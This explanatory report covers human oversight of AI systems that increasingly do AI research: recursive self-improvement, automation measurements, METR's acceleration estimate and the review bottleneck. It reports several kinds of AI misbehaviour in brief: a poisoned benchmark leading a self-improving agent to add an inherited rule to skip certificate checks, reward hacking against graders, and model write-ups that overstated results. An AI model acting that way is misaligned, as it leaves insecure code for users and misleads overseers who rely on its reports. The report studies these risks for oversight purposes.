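# Human Oversight of AI Systems That Help Build Their Successors

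## What recursive self-improvement and oversight mean

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do more of the building. The process has begun. *Technical primer*, an introduction published in November 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that AI agents at AI companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments for the next generation of models. (An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, using software tools.) Human oversight of this work means understanding it and using that understanding to direct, correct or stop it.

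I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described the idea as early as 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people could. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). He also called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*).

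Good's argument moves quickly from designing a better machine to an intelligence explosion, and most of the later dispute is about that step. Experiments take time and computing power, and each gain may be harder to find than the one before. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets out the mathematics. If capability grows by a constant percentage each year, every doubling takes the same time. If better AI also raises that percentage, doublings can come faster and faster, and in theory the curve reaches infinity in a finite time. In real systems, friction usually slows growth long before that, and the curve flattens into an S. Nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about whether progress would speed up or level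 off, though most accepted that an explosion was possible and worth preparing for.

### One program, or a company

Good and many later writers described a single machine. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber later proposed the "Gödel machine", a program that may rewrite its own code only after it has proved mathematically that the rewrite will help. Real engineering can almost never meet that demand, as the Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) points out in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, so current research uses a weaker standard: make the change, run it, and keep it if the scores improve. This matters a good deal for oversight because a test, unlike an advance proof that a change is beneficial, establishes only that the change did well on the test, so somebody has to judge whether the test measured the right thing.

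*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes more exactly what changes. It represents a learning system as *h* = *A*(*B*, *E*), where *h* is the behaviour the system learns, *E* is its experience, and *B* is its inductive bias, the built-in preferences that determine which lessons it draws from that experience. In ordinary machine learning, people typically fix *B* beforehand. In recursive self-improvement, the system revises *B* using an update procedure, *U*, and then revises *U* as well. Each round has four steps: diagnose a limitation, propose a revision, evaluate it, and put it into effect.

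A small experiment on the research system Hyperagents shows why the revision of *U* deserves attention. In Hyperagents, one agent can edit both a second agent, which does the tasks, and its own procedure for making improvements. Pu and colleagues describe how Roesner and Kohno planted tasks in the system's benchmark that used self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority vouches for. The editing agent responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless new tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

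At an AI company, people and AI systems together produce a separate successor model, which the current model has partly designed or trained, rather than a single program rewriting itself. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Today it is probably the whole organisation, made up of its staff, its agents, and the code, data and computers they share. AI R&D automation, the use of AI for parts of AI research and development, can be extensive in such an organisation while people make the final decisions. AISI notes that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

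Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on whether it must be fully autonomous. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human involvement, and AISI likewise uses it for full automation. Pu and colleagues allow that human approval may remain part of the process. So when Anthropic writes that "we are not there yet", it means that AI development is not yet fully autonomous, though the process leading there is well under way.

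The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, distinguishes recursive self-improvement from routine AI-assisted development by whether there is a closed loop. IST's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* defines this as an AI system improving its own architecture, training process or code enough to become meaningfully more capable, and the improved version then making further improvements. A coding agent that fixes more bugs than last year's is more capable, but that alone doesn't close the loop. The loop closes if the agent reworks its own tools and instructions and the next round of reworking goes better as a result. This threshold is hard to identify in practice. IST expects no single breakthrough moment, sees recursive self-improvement already emerging inside companies, and finds no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring or a pause.

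### The stages of building a model

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research and development into four activities: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. The company then decides whether to approve a full-scale training run, and later how to use and release the finished model. A person can inspect or refuse different things at each stage.

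A training recipe is the set of choices a company makes when turning data and computing power into a model, such as which data to use, in what proportions and with what settings. For example, if the current model is weak at long programming tasks, an agent might propose replacing a fifth of the human-written code in the training data with solutions that the model wrote and an automated grader passed.

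A researcher receives the agent's proposal in a ranked list, with reasons. The researcher can read the reasons, ask what the agent left off the list, and refuse to spend computing power on the idea. Refusing at this stage wastes the fewest resources, but the researcher may be wrong to refuse. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

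Next the agent designs the experiment. It writes the code, generates the solutions and sets up two small models that differ only in their data. A person can read the code and sample the solutions, but the most useful check is to examine the grader. If the grader accepts programs that trick the tests without solving the problem, the successor will learn from examples of cheating, and the researcher can delay the experiment until someone repairs the grader. Toner and colleagues report that companies already use language models as judges on a massive scale, to filter training data and to grade solutions. One company employee at the workshop had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone and presumably more than he could have studied closely.

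A person can watch the logs and stop the job while the experiment runs. Agents also make repairs during the run, so the finished experiment may not be exactly the one the researcher approved. Some repairs are easy to check because an engineer can reproduce the fault. Anthropic describes an incident in which a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Its model Claude traced the fault to one obscure debugging setting, reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix, all in about two hours.

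Then the agent reports that the model trained on the new data solves more of the long tasks. The researcher can accept this report, or ask for the raw outputs, repeat the comparison, and test for something the agent did not measure, such as whether the model now cheats more often. If the researcher is not persuaded, they can keep the change out of the recipe.

The people who approve a full training run usually decide on many changes at once. The data change arrives alongside others that also looked good in small experiments, but small experiments can mislead. When Anthropic's agents ran a safety research project from hypothesis to result in April 2026, their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Before the successor is trained, the people who approve the run can ask for a larger trial, remove one of the changes or withhold the computing power.

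Testers can still examine the finished model, and the company can restrict it, retrain it or decline to release it. But Toner and colleagues found that researchers often begin using new models before the public gets them. If the faulty grader went unnoticed and the successor starts generating training data for the next model, the successor may pass on its habit of cheating before anyone decides whether to release it.

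### How much the AI does

The agent in this example did most of the work, and Anthropic now reports this kind of AI involvement on a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI sorted a frontier company's research work into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. According to a summary on the website Envisioning, AI adds nothing at 0, and at 5 it does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. Between those levels, AI first assists, then collaborates, then leads. At level 4, "AI leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's figures.

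In the recipe example, AI would be collaborating if a researcher and an agent worked out the new data mixture together. It would be leading if the researcher asked for a model that was better at long programming tasks and the agent came back with a finished experiment. The published shares are cumulative, so the roughly 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude led in August 2026 is included in the more than 90% where it at least collaborated.

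A high rating shows who did the work but not how well the supervisor understood it, so Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats oversight of agents as a separate measurement.

### Watching and stopping

For Chan and colleagues, oversight has two parts. A person must understand the research process, and must exercise informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-written work for errors. Oversight capacity is the ability to do this, and consists of expertise, time, tools and authority. A company may have the capacity and not use it, because review costs money or because people are careless. Control is the authority and ability to direct development and to halt it. (Researchers also use "AI control" for techniques that contain an uncooperative model, which is a narrower subject.)

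Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate control from oversight. Control operates before or during a system's use and aims to prevent failures, while oversight either sets policy or examines what has already happened. Chan and colleagues instead make control a part of oversight. Both schemes depend on the difference between observing and intervening. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an alarm that flags unusual behaviour, which prevents harm only if the person it alerts can act. An auditor who reads every log of the training run but has no authority over the computers can only describe the faulty grader. A manager who can halt the run but cannot tell a healthy run from a damaged one cannot know when to halt it.

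Adding a person to the process does not by itself provide either ability. Manheim and Homewood describe systems in which a person approves a decision the computer has in effect already made, and the design leaves no room for independent judgement. A person also cannot intervene in a process that finishes before anyone has time to react.

Even people with ample authority can fail as overseers, because there is too much to read or because what they read is too hard to understand. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees at the company would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, and that about 50 of them go to a human reviewer. Even if all 50 are clear, people see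 only a small fraction of the flagged transcripts, and software picks which ones.

More reading time would not help with work that is too hard to understand. Chan and colleagues suggest that automated research might rest on novel mathematics or contain errors of a kind that people are bad at noticing. Manheim and Homewood observe that even the developers of a complex system very often do not understand what a change to its code will do. In the recipe example, the new data might make the model better at programming and also more persuasive in conversation. A researcher could read the one changed line in the configuration file, and every training example behind it, and still be unable to explain why the model became more persuasive.

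Volume and difficulty need different remedies. Manheim and Homewood point out that a second review can catch what a fallible reviewer missed, but cannot make up for understanding that the reviewers lack. Hiring more reviewers or checking a well-chosen sample therefore helps with volume but does little for difficulty. Difficulty calls for better explanations, better tools for looking inside models, or people with different training. In practice, the two problems occur together. Toner and colleagues expect automated research to yield fewer outputs that people can follow and to leave less time for reviewing them, and a hurried reviewer may give up on a result they could have understood with a free week.

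## How much of AI development AI systems now do

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into production, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Other software generated some of the remaining lines, so people wrote even less than the figure implies. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In programming, people now mostly direct and review the work. It is harder to establish how far their part in research has shrunk, because improving a model takes more than code.

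### What code and working hours can show

Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure almost certainly an overstatement of the true gain in productivity. Kwa, a researcher at METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, has tried to work out what it implies for research. He uses a standard economic formula:

*Y* = *C*ᵝ × *N*¹⁻ᵝ

Here *Y* is a researcher's output, *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work (thinking, writing, talking to colleagues), and β is the share of time that coding took before AI. If β is one half and *N* stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

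The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. It falls further if AI uses more lines than a person would for the same work. In an early METR trial, ten developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, and a similar increase at Anthropic would lower the estimate to about 2. People also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that diagrams a project's tasks. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree.

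Researchers give higher numbers. When Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. But people are poor judges of this. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. METR (2026) also gave little weight to a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, criticising its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer.

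A randomised experiment would be better evidence, but such experiments are now difficult to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more and more developers refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI. The developers who benefit most are presumably the most likely to refuse, so the results would understate the benefit. It is also hard to tell how long any one task took when a developer runs several agents at once.

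OpenAI reports an elevenfold rise in agent workdays per researcher, and by mid-August 2026 its agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human one, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. An agent workday is eight hours of running time, so this is nearly 25 hours of agent activity for each day a researcher works. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that running time doesn't measure discoveries or better models. An agent running a hopeless experiment overnight adds as much to the total as one running a good experiment. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of activity because research has many potential bottlenecks.

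The company also announced, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In results it published two months later, agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, and 79% of checks on training runs, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a finished model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Supervisors therefore can't yet rely on an agent to complete a task that would take a person an afternoon, even though it may manage some that would take days.

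Anthropic's rating of its research tasks comes closest to measuring the human role itself. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Part of the increase may come from the way the scale works. If many tasks were just below the "AI leads" level in March, a modest improvement could have moved them all up to it. The figure is good evidence that people are giving up the detailed direction of many tasks, but it doesn't show that research has improved by the same factor.

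### METR's estimate of the acceleration

Agents might do all this work without making the models improve any faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to find out whether agents speed up that improvement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, staffing, AI use and training compute (the computing power used to train models). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

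The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimates that this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes one way of doing the analysis. With other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also lists this result among the study's main limitations. To explain the lower figure, METR suggests that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or that its models may be less tuned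 to benchmarks than its competitors' models. All of these estimates are above 1, so there is good evidence for some acceleration, though the evidence for a doubling is weaker.

The estimate also depends on which models one counts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. A single jump would be much less worrying than a lasting acceleration. He thinks the newer, unreleased models in METR's data rule out this reading, and that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

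Another weakness of benchmarks, which METR acknowledges, is that the acceleration may not extend beyond well-specified tasks that a computer can grade to messier work (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic's models are also approaching the top scores on many of its benchmarks, which makes further gains hard to see. METR has had similar trouble with public models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

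METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. If the company is now moving at 1.9 times its earlier speed, it would be moving at about 1.2 times that speed without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, though it thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. Readers can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) still finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

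If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, since progress depends only partly on their work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, guesses that their labour is now about ten times faster. Models improve through more training compute and better methods. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so methods must be improving two to three times as fast as they were. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have sped up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Cotra's guess is higher because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the speedup at about twelve times.

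Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is for the second quarter of 2026 and includes only help with code, so it doesn't directly contradict Cotra's. But Kwa also calculates that researchers would need to be only about 3.5 times as productive to double overall progress, using a formula that, like Cotra's, weighs labour and computing power almost equally. Cotra's figure is 10 because it also accounts for two things that Kwa's calculation leaves out. Methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.

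### A steadier pace at Google

Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

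AI writes most of the code at both Anthropic and Google, but only Anthropic shows a marked acceleration. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how much AI is speeding up research. Anthropic's agents may do more of the work that matters, or the two companies' indices may behave differently. Google's 88% is also compatible with a large role for AI, since it includes changes that an agent wrote and a person only steered.

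Google's position may be shifting. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He was using the term in its looser sense, which doesn't require full automation. Either AI's contribution grew within weeks, or AI had already been contributing in ways the index didn't show. An executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but it makes the October report harder to cite as proof that nothing is happening.

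### Choosing what to try

AI systems perform best when a person has already set the goal. Anthropic tests each new model on a task in which it must make code for training a small AI system run as fast as possible without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-ups depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so they don't translate into faster training of real models.

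AI systems do less well at inventing new methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. The misleading write-ups may be the most worrying finding for oversight, because a busy supervisor often has little else to rely on.

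Kirgis and colleagues found a similar split between execution and judgement in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). According to Salvaggio's description of the study, they gave agents research questions from papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. The agents worked without seeing the papers, and the original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering on two questions, but the authors rejected both results. The agents had trouble deciding what evidence would settle a question, using feedback, and recognising that an approach had failed. Two questions are a small sample, but the graders knew the problems unusually well.

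Anthropic has compared the judgement of its models with that of its researchers more directly. It picked out 129 moments in real working sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

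Anthropic chose those moments because the researchers had made mistakes, which favors the models. The rise from 51% to 64% still shows improvement, since the set of moments stayed the same. The company also ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been a strong one, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Researchers in the middle of a project don't know which kind of moment they are in. On this evidence, Claude is useful for second opinions, but a company that let it decide would lose many good decisions along with the bad ones.

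Salvaggio thinks that such evidence undermines the larger claims about self-improvement. He argues that much recent progress comes from a training technique that rewards models for answers a computer can check, such as working code or a correct solution in mathematics. METR's benchmarks test much the same abilities. So models may be improving rapidly at what their training rewards but not at the other things needed to build a successor. He also doubts that large numbers of agents can supply the variety that research needs, because they are copies with the same training and tend to converge on the same ideas. He compares the result to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker until the sound is only noise.

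He also notes that METR's report appeared shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut, at which the company hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. That is a reason for caution about Anthropic's own figures. It matters less for METR's figures because METR took no payment, although the evidence came from Anthropic.

Anthropic had already answered the argument about judgement. It says that ideas that transform the field arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If people choose directions while agents do the rest, each person can steer far more research than before. This answer seems right, though limited. Salvaggio gives good reasons to doubt that AI could improve itself indefinitely without people, but his argument doesn't rule out a loop in which people and AI work together and each gain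 speeds up the next.

### When the feedback sustains itself

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, sets out a mathematical condition for such a loop. His model covers the whole system of researchers, AI and computers, and it measures capability by how cheaply the system can do a fixed set of research tasks. Recursive gain, *a*, is the amount by which a small improvement in capability could raise the productivity of later research. Operational closure, χ, is the fraction of this potential benefit that survives testing, review and integration and reaches the successor model. Frontier hardness, σ, is the rate at which further improvement gets harder as capability advances. The three combine into a reproduction number, much like the one that epidemiologists use for a disease:

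*R* = χ*a* / σ

Suppose that a 1% improvement could make later research 1% more productive, that 60% of this benefit gets through, and that the same improvement makes further progress 0.5% harder. Then *R* is 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2. Because this is above 1, the effects of each improvement compound from one generation of models to the next. If closure drops to 40%, perhaps because more of the agents' experiments turn out to be wrong, *R* falls to 0.8 and the effects fade. (These numbers are only for illustration. Burtsev notes that current tests don't yet measure how an improvement in AI affects the productivity of later AI development.)

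High closure doesn't require autonomy. People can take part at every stage if they evaluate and integrate the agents' work efficiently. Even a fully autonomous system has low closure if most of its results are useless. A loop can therefore sustain itself even if AI never becomes able to choose good research questions, as long as people keep choosing them.

The formula does not include the overall speed of research. More staff or computing power can speed up progress without changing *R*, and a loop whose *R* has just passed 1 may at first look like ordinary progress. So METR's finding of rapid acceleration does not prove that self-sustaining feedback has begun at Anthropic, and Google's steady index does not rule it out at Google. Finding out would require estimates of gain and hardness over several generations of models.

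This kind of feedback can also run out. In one of Burtsev's examples, hardness is 2 at today's level of capability, 4 halfway to the limit of current methods, and 10 at four-fifths of the way. If χ*a* stayed at 5, *R* would fall from 2.5 at today's level to 1.25 at the halfway point and 0.5 at four-fifths. Rapid amplification would then end by itself, unless a new kind of method moved the limit.

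However, companies also learn from one another, which raises *R*. Suppose two companies' loops each have an *R* of 0.7, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's advances. Neither loop would sustain itself alone, but together they would, with a combined *R* of 1.1. An assessment of only one company could miss this.

The last factor is delay, because an improvement speeds up research only once it is part of a working successor. This limits how fast the loop can grow, however much computing power a company has. With *R* at 1.2, an initial advantage takes at least 1.9 years to double if generations are six months apart, but could double in just under a year if they are three months apart. A company that wants to go faster therefore has a strong reason to shorten the cycle, which includes the time people spend checking.

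### The time left for checking

Faster progress leaves less time to check each step, whether or not the feedback sustains itself. At the earlier pace, a team of ten reviewers who each spend 20 hours a week on oversight would have 10,400 hours to examine a year's worth of progress. The table applies METR's estimates to this team, assuming that it doesn't grow or work faster. The last column shows how many weeks' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, a company makes during an eleven-week assessment like METR's.

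| Pace relative to earlier rate | Weeks needed for a year's worth of earlier progress | Reviewer hours available | Progress during an eleven-week assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 10,400 | 11 weeks' worth |
| 1.4 | 37 | 7,400 | 15 weeks' worth |
| 1.9 | 27 | 5,500 | 21 weeks' worth |
| 2.8 | 19 | 3,700 | 31 weeks' worth |

Under METR's main estimate, the reviewers lose nearly half their hours. An outside assessor who leaves after eleven weeks describes a company that has since made about as much progress as it used to make in five months.

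Individual supervisors could have even less time to check work. A manager who spends one hour a week on a researcher's project has 90 seconds to review each hour of work in a 40-hour week. If Cotra is right and the researcher now gets through ten times as much, the manager has nine seconds for what used to be an hour's work.

Human review also takes up a larger share of development time as AI speeds up the other work. Suppose a company takes 26 weeks to produce a new model and spends six of them on human review, or 23% of the total. If AI halves the other 20 weeks, the cycle shrinks to 16 weeks and review takes up 38% of it. To return to 23%, the company would have to cut review to three weeks, even if the new model were harder to understand than the last.

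## Why the need for review can outgrow the ability to review

A company can check more work than it did a year ago and still oversee its research less well if the amount of work that needs checking has grown faster. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as oversight demand minus oversight achieved. Oversight demand is how much oversight the development process needs, given its volume, its error rate and the stakes. Oversight achieved is how well people actually understand the process and how much control they exercise over it.

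Nobody can measure the gap in absolute terms, because the amount of oversight that research needs depends on how much speed and money one would give up for safety, and people disagree about that. Chan and colleagues avoid this dispute by asking only what raises or lowers the demand for oversight. People can then agree that the gap is widening even if they disagree about whether today's level of review is excessive or recklessly low.

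### What widens and narrows the gap

The need for review grows with the amount of work produced, and AI systems can produce more code, experiments and decisions in a week than people can. In April 2026, for example, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years, and a thorough review would have to cover all of it.

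The need for review also grows if AI makes more mistakes than people do. This may happen because the AI lacks the ability, because someone tampered with its training data, or because it learned reward hacking, which means satisfying the test without doing the task. Faster progress also raises the stakes, because a single decision to train the next model could bring a larger jump in capability than it would today.

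If AI makes fewer mistakes than people, the need for review falls. According to Anthropic, many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, and the company expects it to be better within a year. But a company that produces eight times as much code has to cut its error rate by seven-eighths just to keep the number of errors constant.

Automation can also increase oversight capacity. Agents that take over routine coding leave researchers more time for review, and AI can help build checking tools that are cheaper or better than human reviewers. A company can monitor agents around the clock, which employees would not tolerate, and agents leave detailed logs. But a company that needs fewer people to do research may keep fewer people who could review it. Those who remain may have to make decisions in a hurry and may lose the detailed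 knowledge of the code that comes from writing it.

Capacity to review helps only if people use it. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers may spend the hours they save on advancing capabilities, which adds to the demand for review. A researcher may also give an agent instructions and never look at what it does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". It also cites Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who in July 2026 placed Anthropic on the third step of his scale of AI adoption, "pushing toward 4". People on the third step already manage agents only by exception. Selsam and Cherny's colleagues are presumably among the people best able to read this code, so they don't lack the expertise to review it.

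Chan and colleagues also describe a broader loss of oversight. If a handful of people can run the research with AI, they can also decide to develop and release something dangerous, with few colleagues in a position to object.

### How quickly defects get through

Suppose a company's researchers and AI agents make 1,000 changes to its code each week, 2% of these have a serious defect, and reviewers catch 70% of the defects in the changes they read. The company then increases its output to 8,000 changes a week, but its reviewers can still read only 1,000.

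| Changes a week | Review | Serious defects | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | People read every change | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| 1,000 | People have time for every change but read half | 20 | 7 | 13 |
| 8,000 | People read 1,000 changes | 160 | 14 | 146 |
| 8,000 | People read 1,000, and software checks everything | 160 | 63 | 97 |
| 8,000 | People read every change | 160 | 112 | 48 |

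Output grows eightfold, but escaped defects grow 24-fold, from 6 to 146. The reviewers are as good and work as hard as before. They still catch 14 defects each week, but nobody looks at the other 7,000 changes.

In the fourth row, an automated reviewer catches a third of all defects, including a third of those that people miss or never see. This is a large improvement, but 97 defects still escape. To get back to six escaped defects, the company would need its agents to make serious errors in only about 0.12% of changes, a sixteenth of the original rate. More defects would escape if the automated reviewer tended to miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code.

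Reviewers can catch more defects by choosing which changes to read. If they could pick out 1,000 changes that contained half of all the defects, they would catch 56 instead of 14, and with the software's help about 69 would escape. Sorting changes by risk is therefore worthwhile, but someone has to know in advance which ones are risky. Even in the last row, where the company hires eight times as many equally good reviewers, eight times as many defects escape as at the start.

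### Why speed puts pressure on review

Few companies would hire eight times as many reviewers, and a principle from computing called Amdahl's law explains why they might be tempted to do the opposite. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit how fast the whole can go. If review takes a share *r* of the original time and everything else becomes *k* times faster, the overall speed-up is:

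*S* = 1 / (*r* + (1 − *r*) / *k*)

Suppose review takes 20% of the total time and AI makes the other 80% of the work ten times faster. The whole process then takes 0.2 + 0.08, or 28%, of the time it used to, which makes it about 3.6 times faster. Even if the other work became instantaneous, the process would be only five times faster than before.

Doubling the agents' speed again would raise the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.2, but halving review time would raise it to 5.6 without new technology. So the faster the agents become, the more a company gains from cutting review, even if its staff care about safety as much as before.

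Anthropic says it has already run into this limit. As its staff and agents produced more code, human code review became "a new bottleneck". The company gives no figures for how long changes wait or how many hours its reviewers work, so its statement is good evidence of the pressure on review but not that review has become worse. The bottleneck is reassuring in one way, because it means the company still waits for review.

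Anthropic has responded in part by having Claude check proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they enter the codebase. The company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service, and found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of those bugs before they reached users.

This number is useful because all of those bugs had got past whatever checks were in place at the time, so it estimates what the software adds to existing review. That is also the quantity assumed in the fourth row of the table. But the bugs had caused trouble on a public website, where failures are easy to notice, while a faulty grader in a training run might not crash anything. Anthropic also credits the code to its engineers, so the test is weaker evidence of how well Claude finds mistakes in code that Claude wrote. And the company doesn't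 report how often the tool raises false alarms, which take up the human time it is supposed to save.

### What happened to review in open-source projects

Outsiders can inspect the review records of open-source projects, though not those of AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 code repositories on GitHub, the largest site for sharing software. The repositories belonged to 179 AI developers and 45 larger organisations with notable AI projects. The researchers compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026.

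They studied pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that others can comment on before the project accepts them. The sample contained between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. For each one, they checked whether anyone other than the author had formally reviewed it within eight weeks. For those that had a human review, they counted the comments on particular lines of code and divided the total by the number of lines changed. They excluded comments by bots and counted at most 20 comments per reviewer on each pull request, so that a few long arguments would not distort the result.

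Among 337 regular contributors, the median person submitted about 6,300 lines of code per quarter in early 2024 and 17,700 in the second quarter of 2026. Meanwhile, human reviewers' comments fell from 3.96 per thousand lines in early 2024 to 1.82 by June 2026 on pull requests with no detectable use of AI, and to 1.44 on those with traces of it.

The share of pull requests that received a human review hardly changed, so a manager who tracked only whether each change had been reviewed would have noticed almost nothing. The share was about 78% in early 2024 and 79% in June 2026 for work without traces of AI. For work with such traces it was 71%, but this difference disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors.

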